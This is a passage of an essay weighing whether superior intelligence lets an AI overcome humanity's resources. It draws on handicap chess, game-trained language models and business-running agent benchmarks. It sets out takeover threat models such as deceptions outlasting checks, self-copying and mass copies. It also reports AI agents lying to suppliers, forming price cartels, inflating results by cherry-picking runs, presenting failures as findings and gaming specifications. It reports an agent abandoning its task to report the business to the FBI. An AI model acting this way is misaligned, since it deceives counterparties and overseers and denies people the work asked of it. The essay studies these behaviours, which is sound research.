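Several commenters pointed out that you would expect a modest average if other traits also matter. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, such as intelligence and stamina, and a board picks the best of a thousand candidates. On average, the winner will be only about one standard deviation above average in each trait, which is close to the figure for heads of large firms. So the Swedish scores are compatible with intelligence mattering as much as any other trait.

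The same calculation also gives Barak and Edelman some support, because it shows extreme intelligence to be a poor substitute for being fairly good at everything. A candidate who was average in the other nine traits would have to be about ten standard deviations above average in intelligence to match that winner. But an AI might be good at several of the ten traits, and we can't learn from data on humans what happens ten standard deviations above average.

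### A hundred steps without a dead end

The essay's other argument from the horizon, that dead ends make long tasks exponentially harder to learn, can be put as a formula. If the risk of a dead end is p at each of H steps, then

chance of reaching an informative result = (1 − p)^H

With a 5% risk of failure at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the learner gets one useful result in about 169 attempts. With 200 steps, it gets one in about 28,500.

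But the result is very sensitive to p. If the risk per step falls from 5% to 1%, the learner completes 100 steps 37% of the time. OpenAI Five could learn from very long games of Dota 2 partly because few single mistakes in Dota are fatal. Saving progress also helps. At a 5% risk per step, a learner that saves every ten steps completes each stretch 60% of the time. It needs about 17 attempts at these stretches to finish all 100 steps, compared with 169 attempts at all 100 steps without saving. Governments can't save their progress, but a learner that begins with broad knowledge, whether a person or a language model, can avoid many of the dead ends. The argument therefore applies much less to such a learner than to one that starts from nothing.

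Barak and Edelman concluded that developers would train powerful systems mainly on short tasks with quick results. They doubted that such training would produce long-term goals, and gave the example of GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word. Once a text has repeated "blah" ten times, another "blah" is easy to predict. So a program that maximised its accuracy over a whole document it wrote itself might make a few bad predictions at the start so that it could then write "blah" for ever. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

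### Danger without better plans

The commenter who replied to the essay in most detail accepted that AI might be no better than people at long-range planning, but described how developers could accidentally create an AI with long-term goals. In this scenario, a firm that uses AI to write software judges the software by its results, such as whether users complain. Some AIs learn to fake the results, perhaps by deleting complaints. The firm discovers some of this weeks later and trains against it, which may produce either an honest AI or one that hides its tampering for longer. If the firm repeats this often enough, it could end up with an AI whose deceptions last longer than anybody's checks. The commenter's admittedly wild guess was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind. Another participant expected firms to try to prevent it, since a dishonest AI would harm them much as dishonest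 accounts do.

Another commenter thought that an AI without an advantage in long-range planning would choose short plans, such as breaking into computers and copying itself onto them, which takes engineering skill more than foresight. Barak expected defenders to have AI tools too, so attackers and defenders would keep finding flaws much as they do now, without either side necessarily gaining.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, had already argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat humanity. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies, working fast and acting together, could be a match for humanity even if each had only ordinary ability.

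In Karnofsky's scenario the AIs' advantage is having more workers, so diminishing returns to better plans hardly affect his argument, but it has other weaknesses. The copies need data centres, which people own and can switch off, at least at the start. Copies of one system also tend to share its blind spots, as KataGo's did, so a hundred million of them may be less formidable than a hundred million different people. The arithmetic also doesn't rule out people running most of the copies themselves.

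### The firm with a human chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare people who have AI tools with an AI that plans for itself by imagining two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They say that to take control of the world, an AI would have to beat the equivalent of the first firm, not just people working without AI. That would require AI that makes long-term plans to be much more useful in several important fields than AI that handles only short tasks.

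An adviser in the human-led firm must be able to explain its recommendations, for example by saying that selling at a loss will increase the firm's market share. An AI chief executive's plan might have no such explanation. It could be like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is a good answer to every possible sequence of replies. The board would have to follow the plan for years on trust. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to this, or that such plans work in an unpredictable world. They add that good ideas are usually easier to check than to find. For example, it took generations of physicists to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it in a few years.

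Barak and Edelman's own footnote about chess weakens their case. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. If the same happens in strategy, a human chief executive will get the best results by always agreeing with her AI advisers. One commenter asked how easily a human with an AI adviser could become a mere appendage to it. The essay has no good answer beyond the hope that strategy will stay unlike chess. Firms that AI agents run by themselves now provide some direct evidence.

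### Knowing that you will lose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use chess differently in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A beginner playing Stockfish can't predict which moves will beat her, because she would have to be as good as Stockfish to do that, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think people facing a superintelligence would be in the same position, so they should not feel safe just because nobody can describe its winning plan.

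The Elo rating system makes the beginner's prediction exact. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, and a draw counts as half a win, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. That gap gives him one chance in 1.3 million of winning, and he suspected that his real chance was even lower.

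Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one can predict the winner without predicting the moves. But the rating formula is reliable because it summarises a vast number of games that began with equal forces. When titotal played Stockfish without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. His rating hadn't changed, so the ratings alone no longer predicted the result.

Timothy Lee raises this objection in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Chess players start with equal resources, so a difference in skill can decide the game. An AI trying to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which would not want to give theirs up. Lee also doubts that anyone, however clever, can predict battles or elections well enough to control them. Cleverer people can think of better experiments, but they still have to run them, and the results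 still regularly surprise them. He thinks gaining experience is often the slow part. He agrees with Barak and Edelman on this point, though he relies more on the complexity of events like battles and elections than on the length of the time horizon.

### Using an extra queen

A full set of chess pieces is worth 39 points by the standard values, not counting the king. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30, so titotal began with 30% more material. His plan was to avoid gross mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the lead is 27 to 18, or 50%. Exchanges also simplify the board, which leaves the stronger player fewer ways to set traps. The same plan makes sense for any side with more resources but less skill.

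An extra rook helped titotal much less than an extra queen did. He lost about twenty games in a row before he drew one, and he needed about thirty more to win one. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time he could use the rook, he had often lost most of his advantage. An army with large reserves far from the front has a similar problem.

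Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this experiment because it doesn't account for human mistakes. Past matches between masters and programs are more informative.

### From Komodo to Leela

In January 2016 Hikaru Nakamura played four handicap games against Komodo, one of the strongest chess programs of the time (ChessBase, *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo*, 2016). Komodo gave up a pawn in two games and a rook for a knight in another, and in the fourth it let Nakamura make several opening moves for free. Nakamura drew the first three games and lost the last. He was rated 2787 and Komodo 3368, so his expected score in normal games was about 3%. He scored 37.5%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 90 points instead of 580. These small handicaps were therefore worth nearly 500 points, although four games are very few and human and program ratings may not be strictly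 comparable. According to *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski*, grandmasters had until then beaten Komodo only with larger handicaps, such as two pawns.

In April 2020 the chess engine Komodo started each game of a match without one of its knights and lost 5–1 to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon. Each player had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that about three-quarters of the predictions before the match, including many by grandmasters, favoured the computer. Smerdon wrote in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he blundered in the opening of the first game and lost his extra piece almost at once. He won the other five games, mostly by exchanging pieces at the right moments and winning the endgames.

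The programs improved after 2023, when Leela's developers began adapting it to handicaps. The ordinary version handled missing pieces badly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), it played as if its missing bishops were still on the board and neglected the weaknesses their absence created. The developers trained special networks on handicap games and added a search setting called contempt, which makes the program choose moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply less well.

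Thinking longer could make the adapted program play worse. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that without its queen, Leela did best when it examined only about 800 positions per move. With more search, it began to play like an ordinary engine. A deep search finds the one reply that spoils a trap, so the program rejects the trap even if hardly any human would find that reply. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, had the opposite problem when it relied too heavily on its opponent behaving like a copy of itself. A new kind of search that keeps assuming a fallible opponent fixed Leela's problem and added about 150 points against people online.

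The developers' early announcement, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, gave Leela without a queen a Lichess rating of about 1800. Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that by spring 2025 a player needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even with it when Leela moved first, and 2607 when the human did. The early figure came from slower games, which favour people, so the true improvement was smaller than these ratings suggest. It was still large, and it came from modelling human mistakes. Komodo had lost to Smerdon even though it was already far better than any human at ordinary chess.

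### More time for the humans

Most of these results come from games in which each player has only a few minutes. On 29 November 2025, chess players in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move against Leela, which moved at its usual fast pace on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of 31 games it started without a rook.

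That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 155 points under the Elo formula. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed at about 2321, the level of a strong master. In fast games with the same handicap, it had scored 75% against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, a performance of about 2909. The humans' extra time therefore lowered Leela's performance by almost 600 points. The developers estimate roughly 70 points for each unit of material, so the drop is nearly as large as the effect of giving up another queen.

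The figures below are estimates of the international (FIDE) rating a human needs for an even match. The estimates for a missing queen come from *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, and the others come from Leela Chess Zero's 2025 and 2026 reports.

| Leela gives up | Human's time | Rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | Nakamura's level |
| Queen | 1 minute, plus 1 second a move | 2550 |
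| Queen | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2350 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 2600 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2900 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2400 |
| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2600 |

If the estimate for slow games is right, Magnus Carlsen, rated about 2850, would score about 93% in slow games against Leela playing without a rook. In fast games he would be roughly level with it.

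Even with time to think, the Jerusalem players found it hard to win with an extra rook. All five wins required an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. In the queen-for-knight contest of 2026, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and Leela Chess Zero reports that players often failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead. Practice helped, though. Xiong had a losing record on his first day but went on to win the contest, and he said it had been useful to play many one-minute games against Leela without its queen.

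The online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder challenge while losers keep trying, and that people play too fast because Leela does. The Jerusalem players competed for prize money under supervision, so their results are better evidence. But many were aged 12 to 23 and probably stronger than their ratings, which would make Leela's performance look worse than it was.

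Skill also can't make up for every disadvantage. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess in his life, beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights, after about forty minutes and nine earlier attempts. He remembered some advice from chess books he read as a child, such as exchanging pieces when ahead. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, he could check each of its possible moves for danger.

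### What a pawn is worth

Handicap chess therefore supports a modest version of the claim that brains beat brawn. A skilled player can overcome a large material disadvantage, but beyond some point even a superhuman player loses to a novice. We can't infer from chess where that point lies in politics or war, because even in chess, a given gain in skill doesn't always make up for the same amount of material.

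Each extra unit of material is worth about 70 rating points to people facing Leela, but far more to programs facing each other. Strong players rarely waste an advantage, so an extra pawn matters more to them than to amateurs. In *Komodo vs. Movsesian*, Kaufman estimated from simulated games that the pawn in front of the king's bishop was worth about 650 points, and a rook for a knight about 500. In one set of twelve games, the side that had given up a rook for a knight received about thirty times as much thinking time but still lost three games and won only one, with eight draws.

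This bears on Lee's argument from chess in Understanding AI. He points out that a person can easily avoid being crushed by a chess program by running a copy and playing the moves it recommends. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly ahead of its rivals, which would catch up within months. When opponents are nearly equal in skill, a material advantage decides the outcome. Suppose people's best available AI is the equivalent of 100 points weaker than a hostile one. With equal forces, they would score 36%. With the extra pawn, by Kaufman's estimate, they would have a net lead of 550 points and score 96%.

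So handicap chess is discouraging for people who rely on superior resources alone, but fairly encouraging for those who also have AI nearly as good as their opponent's, as in Barak and Edelman's imaginary contest between two firms. The calculation assumes that the borrowed AI gives honest advice, that its owners follow that advice, and that the best AI is only slightly better than the rest. If one developer got far ahead, the humans would be back in the Jerusalem players' position.

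The conversion to real conflict also fails for other reasons. Chess players can count the pieces, but nobody agrees on how many divisions a loyal ally is worth, and a government may not know whether an ally is loyal. titotal notes that secrecy, betrayal and new technology should all favour the cleverer side in the real world. He adds that an AI's disadvantage in resources could be far greater than a queen if the world's armed forces discovered its plot while it still depended on people for electricity.

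Experts have also misjudged how much material better play can make up for in chess, despite centuries of human experience with the game. Most expected Komodo to beat Smerdon even though it started without a knight, but it lost heavily. Sanders made the opposite mistake, underestimating how well an engine could do without its queen, at least in fast games. Confident estimates of the resources needed to contain a superhuman AI deserve at least as much suspicion.

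Lee offers a historical comparison instead. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped Britain read German messages, but neither gained much political power. Their ideas were useless without uranium plants and radio stations, which governments controlled, and Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge though they were less clever. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence automatically brings power. However, Fermi and Turing weren't trying to take over, and they wanted the Allies to win.

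## 2025–2026: language models trained on games and checkable tasks

KataGo learned only Go, and AlphaGo Zero also had no knowledge of war, trade or human behaviour. A general language model starts a new task having learned from much of what people have written about these subjects. If asked how to respond to a rival's steel tariff, it can suggest a matching tariff, a legal complaint or a private deal on another issue. It can start without a list of legal moves, a simulator or any practice on trade disputes.

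It is harder to make the model better than the people it learned from. Developers do this largely with reinforcement learning, the kind of reward-based training AlphaGo used, and they rely heavily on checkable tasks, whose results a program can mark right or wrong. A program can't mark a trade strategy that way, so for general models, the argument from games depends on whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that aren't checkable.

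### What a proof checker supplies

In the basic method, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program marks the answer. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. An attempt may contain more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a single mark doesn't show which of them led to the result. Dwarkesh Patel contrasts this with AlphaGo in his introduction to *Eric Jang*, the podcast interview about rebuilding a Go program. AlphaGo's search finds a better choice at every move, so its network can learn from each one. A language model trained on final marks learns much less from each attempt and needs a great many of them, which is practical only if each takes little computation.

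A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. It provides all three conditions that real conflict is said to lack. The rules are closed, because the checker rejects any step they don't allow. The objective is fixed, because somebody writes down the theorem in advance. And a model can try repeatedly, because submitting a thousand bad proofs doesn't change the theorem or use up the model's chance to prove it.

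A test suite does nearly the same for software. The programming language determines what each line does, the tests define success, and a developer can restore the original program after every failure. Mathematics is far richer than Go, but as a training task it is more like Go than like a tariff dispute.

### Noughts and crosses, then algebra

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether playing games makes language models better at other things. The models played three small text games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses; Simple Negotiation, a trading game; and Kuhn poker, a three-card bluffing game much like Ann and Bob's. The researchers then tested them on eight sets of exam questions, mostly competition mathematics, with some science and general knowledge. The game training included no such questions.

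A win earned a reward of 1 and a loss −1, and nothing before the end of the game counted. Since one seat often has an advantage, the program compared each result with the average for that game and seat:

A = R − b
b ← αb + (1 − α)R

R is the reward, b is the running average, and α sets how slowly the average changes. A, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces what the model wrote. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win (R = 1) then has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. When the researchers left out the separate averages for each player, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their general reasoning scores fell from 44% to 40%.

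With the averages in place, every model improved. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger language model. These are the average exam scores, in per cent:

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
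| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised the first model's score to 43.4, which was most of the gain from training on all three games. To find out what carried over, Liu and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, for example by comparing what happens after a fold and after a call in poker, or by trying n = 0 and then n = 1 in algebra. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer exam questions call for it.

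Training on games may have taught the models to reason in this way, or it may have prompted them to use an ability they already had. Several of the results favour the second explanation. The three models marked "Base", which had learned to continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two had already had further training and gained 2 points or less. Before its game training, the base model also won less often at noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker than a player choosing at random. Bad planning alone would not explain this, and the model may have failed to give valid moves.

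The game-trained model won 59.5% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over the three training games and three new ones. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this training. At Simple Negotiation, the closest of the six games to diplomacy, the game-trained model won only 33.2%, although it had practised that game, while the instruction-tuned model won 46.2%.

The choice of opponent did matter. Models trained against random players did not improve. Those trained against a fixed opponent improved for a while, then learned to exploit it and stopped gaining on the exams. This fits Sutskever's view that an equally matched opponent forces a player to keep improving. However, the self-play models beat versions of themselves from 16 training steps earlier only 51% or 52% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the opponent remained challenging, but a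 model that had stopped getting better at the games would also win about half the time.

### Two barriers

A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is no help anywhere else. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, call this barrier to transfer "domain specificity". Their other barrier, "contextual stasis", is that the rules and setting of a game stay the same throughout, whereas each step in a mathematics problem creates a new problem to solve. They tried to remove both barriers by changing the training signal:

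A′ = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

GPT-4 read a sample of the games and gave the reasoning in each two scores. The score φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The score ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent as the game goes on. A win with an advantage of 0.6 counts for 0.5 if φ is 0.5 and ψ is 1. If the model won with the same advantage by repeating a rule about kings, φ might be 0 and ψ −1. The win would then count for −0.2, so training would discourage that way of winning.

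Under the formula, a loss with an advantage of −1 counts in full against a model that reasoned abstractly, but φ cancels the penalty if the model relied on card lore. Although this penalizes abstract reasoning more heavily, GPT-4's scores for abstraction rose during training.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games. Its score on a programming test rose by 10 points. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 10% to 20%, but the AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain is three more correct answers.

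Feng and colleagues' rerun of SPIRAL is a further reason for caution. Using the original code, they trained a model that scored 45% on another competition, the 2023 AMC, compared with 50% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same competition. Feng and colleagues also report better results than SPIRAL on three unfamiliar games, but from only ten matches per game. Their reward also includes GPT-4's judgment of the model's reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the games alone.

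Together, the two studies are decent evidence that small models can get better at exams by playing games. This is far transfer, and it counts against the claim that what a system learns from a game is useful only in that game. But neither study measured strategy against people, which differs from taking an exam because an exam question has one right answer and doesn't react to whoever is answering it.

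### Chess lessons

Researchers have looked for the same effect in children. In 2016, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess teaching and found that pupils who took chess lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more in mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills than pupils who didn't. But almost none of these studies gave the other pupils a new activity, so the chess players might have done better because they enjoyed something new or got extra attention from an adult.

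Sala and Gobet's 2017 review, *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, examined whether chess, music and memory training improve other skills. Better-designed studies tended to find smaller benefits, and those that gave the comparison group another activity found little or none. Sala and Gobet favour the explanation that expertise consists largely of knowledge specific to its field. For example, a chess master recognises thousands of typical arrangements of pieces, but this knowledge doesn't help with learning fractions.

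A plausible reason that poker helps a language model with algebra, while chess doesn't help a child with fractions, is that the model had already read a great deal of algebra and the games changed how it went about answering. A child who hasn't learned fractions has no such knowledge for chess lessons to bring out. The models that imitated games are roughly equivalent to the children who were given another activity, and imitation gave the two Qwen models more than half as much gain as self-play did.

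If this is right, training on games or proofs could help a general model with strategy to the extent that it helps the model use what it has read about strategy. It would not supply knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what a particular finance minister will do next month.

### Proofs, training methods and office work

AI systems have had their greatest successes of 2026 in work that a program can check, such as proving famous conjectures in mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that OpenAI's new results in August came with proofs that others could check independently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, after helping to solve long-open problems.

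Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. This is an advance on AlphaGo Zero, which needed the rules of Go from the start. But these games have fixed rules for the player to find, and a government can't count on a rival to follow fixed rules.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training on text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours on specialised processors and no internet access.

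By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After the researchers adjusted for this, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably read the paper did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results, so the method was hard to reproduce as well as to invent.

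Both of the original models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so if a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. A general who ran ten war games whose results depended partly on chance, and kept the plan with the best result, would overestimate that plan in the same way, perhaps without knowing it.

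This test had a numerical score, as Go does, but feedback was slow, expensive and unreliable, because trying an idea meant training a model and the result was noisy. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, by contrast, an attempt takes seconds. Models had to shorten the time needed to train a small network to recognise pictures with 94% accuracy. According to the title, Fable reached the state of the art ("SOTA") and also gamed the specification, which means satisfying the wording of a task in a way its designers didn't intend, a problem Wiener warned about.

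So the same family of models did very well at AI research when feedback was fast and badly when it was slow. In real conflict, the speed of feedback matters more than whether a score exists. A government can measure its trade deficit, but it waits months for the figure and can't tell how much of any change was luck.

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than at jobs that called for judgment. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the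 models it was studying.

Each step of the experiment ran as coded, so no test would have caught that error. Somebody had to notice that the result made no sense. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

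### Is the chasm growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. An AI with an excellent plan for a trade dispute would still need officials to read the plan, trust it and carry it out.

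Epoch's results support the claim that there is a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, but it is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Scores on some checkable tests are now too close to 100% to rise much further, while the open-ended scores can still rise a lot. Epoch also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That is reasonable for a test of what remains to be automated, but the average then leaves out some of the progress. A fair measure would keep the same tasks and standard for several years.

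Some evidence suggests that language models can also do well at tasks a program can't mark, such as writing a twist ending. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked the model for the most impressive thing he could show his readers, and from that one request it made a video with a twist ending. He judged the video to be at about the level of a human expert. But this is one person's opinion of one video, and Mollick says the model's abilities remain uneven. His definition of near-human AI also leaves out dealing with other people, which a strategist almost always has to do.

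If extra training on proofs and code alone made a model much better at open-ended work, as rated by judges who didn't know which version they were assessing, that would be strong evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' view. SPIRAL has roughly this design, but it tests the model with exams. Someone could replace the exams with negotiations against people and see whether the trained model still does better. If models improved only on tasks that a program could mark, the chasm would look much more permanent.

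Even a model that passed all of Epoch's tests might be a poor strategist. The tests cover office work, hardly any of which involves an opponent, and nobody at Epoch works against the model during them.

### France wins on culture

The strategy game Civilization VI adds rivals and a choice of objectives. Each player builds up a country over hundreds of turns and can win in any of six ways: science, culture, conquest, religion, diplomacy or a high score. The game is bounded, but players have to decide which kind of victory to pursue and work out what their rivals are pursuing.

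*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) introduces CivBench, a test of language-model agents in this game. Its developer, who builds AI for governments, had earlier written a quiz of 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British law and government, on which GPT-5 scored 99.26%. He decided that the quiz measured a model's memory rather than its ability to govern, and looked for a test that would require a model to maintain a coherent plan over hundreds of decisions.

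In the game that gave the article its title, the agent was ahead by the middle, with the leading trade network, alliances on every border, and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for a hundred turns. By the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop France. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305, but France still won.

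The agent carried out its own plan well but hadn't checked what its rivals were planning. This seems a serious weakness in a strategist, though it may be partly due to how the agent saw the game. A person looking at the screen sees a map, moving units and notices about what rivals are doing. The agent received only text, and only when it requested information through 76 software tools, so it couldn't see a threat it didn't ask about. An interface with automatic warnings might have saved it. But real governments also miss things they haven't asked anyone to watch.

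Instructions alone may not be enough. In another game, the agent played India and built a powerful scientific economy while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them. Developers could probably fix this failure with a program that checks all six kinds of victory every few turns, but they could not write a complete list of the ways to win a trade dispute, because a rival may be pursuing something the government never thought to measure.

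## 2025–2026: agents running simulated and real businesses

Developers can test an AI agent on nearly the same small business in simulation and in reality, which they can't do with a war. Since 2025, they have put language-model agents in charge of simulated and real shops and judged them by their bank balances. The best models now make thousands of dollars in the simulated shops, but in three short trials with real money in 2026, no agent made a profit.

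### Reporting a vending machine to the FBI

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model looks up wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula determines what customers buy, based on each product's reference price, normal level of sales and price elasticity (the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price). It also accounts for the weather, the season and the day of the week. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, the company behind several of these experiments.

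Suppose a drink sells ten cans a day at a reference price of $2 and has an elasticity of −2. If the agent buys cans at $1, its most profitable selling price is $2, and it makes $10 a day. If it buys them at $1.50, its most profitable price is $2.25, but it sells only 7.5 cans a day on average and makes about $5.60. Pricing can't make up for an expensive supplier, so much of the strategy in this simulation is getting supplies cheaply.

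Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that collapsed. The cause was usually trivial. For example, a model tried to stock the machine on the morning of a delivery, before the goods had arrived, when a person would have checked again later. In one run Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. When told to carry on, it replied that the business was dead and that this was now solely a law enforcement matter.

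Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models failed because their memory was full. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models, the day memory filled up was hardly correlated with the day sales stopped. The models seem to have failed at execution, since the winning plan was simple and Sonnet followed it for months in its good runs.

### Fake quotes and a price cartel

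Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge, change the deal or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. A model needs between 3,000 and 6,000 messages to complete the year. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, again starting from $500. The top models work at a steady rate all year, so they have largely overcome the collapses of early 2025. They also get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers.

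Some agents get good prices by lying. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had really paid, cut them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, its supplier refused it a discount, so it told a competitor that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. GPT-6 Sol, which came second overall with $14,428, also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying by Andon's standard, which counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its working text or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

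In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade with each other. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Futurism describes a game in which Claude's cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also directed rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

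The Arena is closer to real conflict than a proof or a programming test, because its agents have rivals and can deceive them. But the suppliers and rivals are language models too. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object in *CEO-BENCH* that a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that no real business would believe. A real wholesaler could ask to see an invoice, or stop dealing with a customer who had lied. The Arena is therefore good evidence that models will try these tactics, but much weaker evidence that the tactics would work on people.

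新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November. The model identified the simulation as a test and recalled the original paper's formula for demand. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap, often correctly. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score is hard to interpret, because a model may run a business differently when it identifies the customers as simulated.

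### A rule that beat every model

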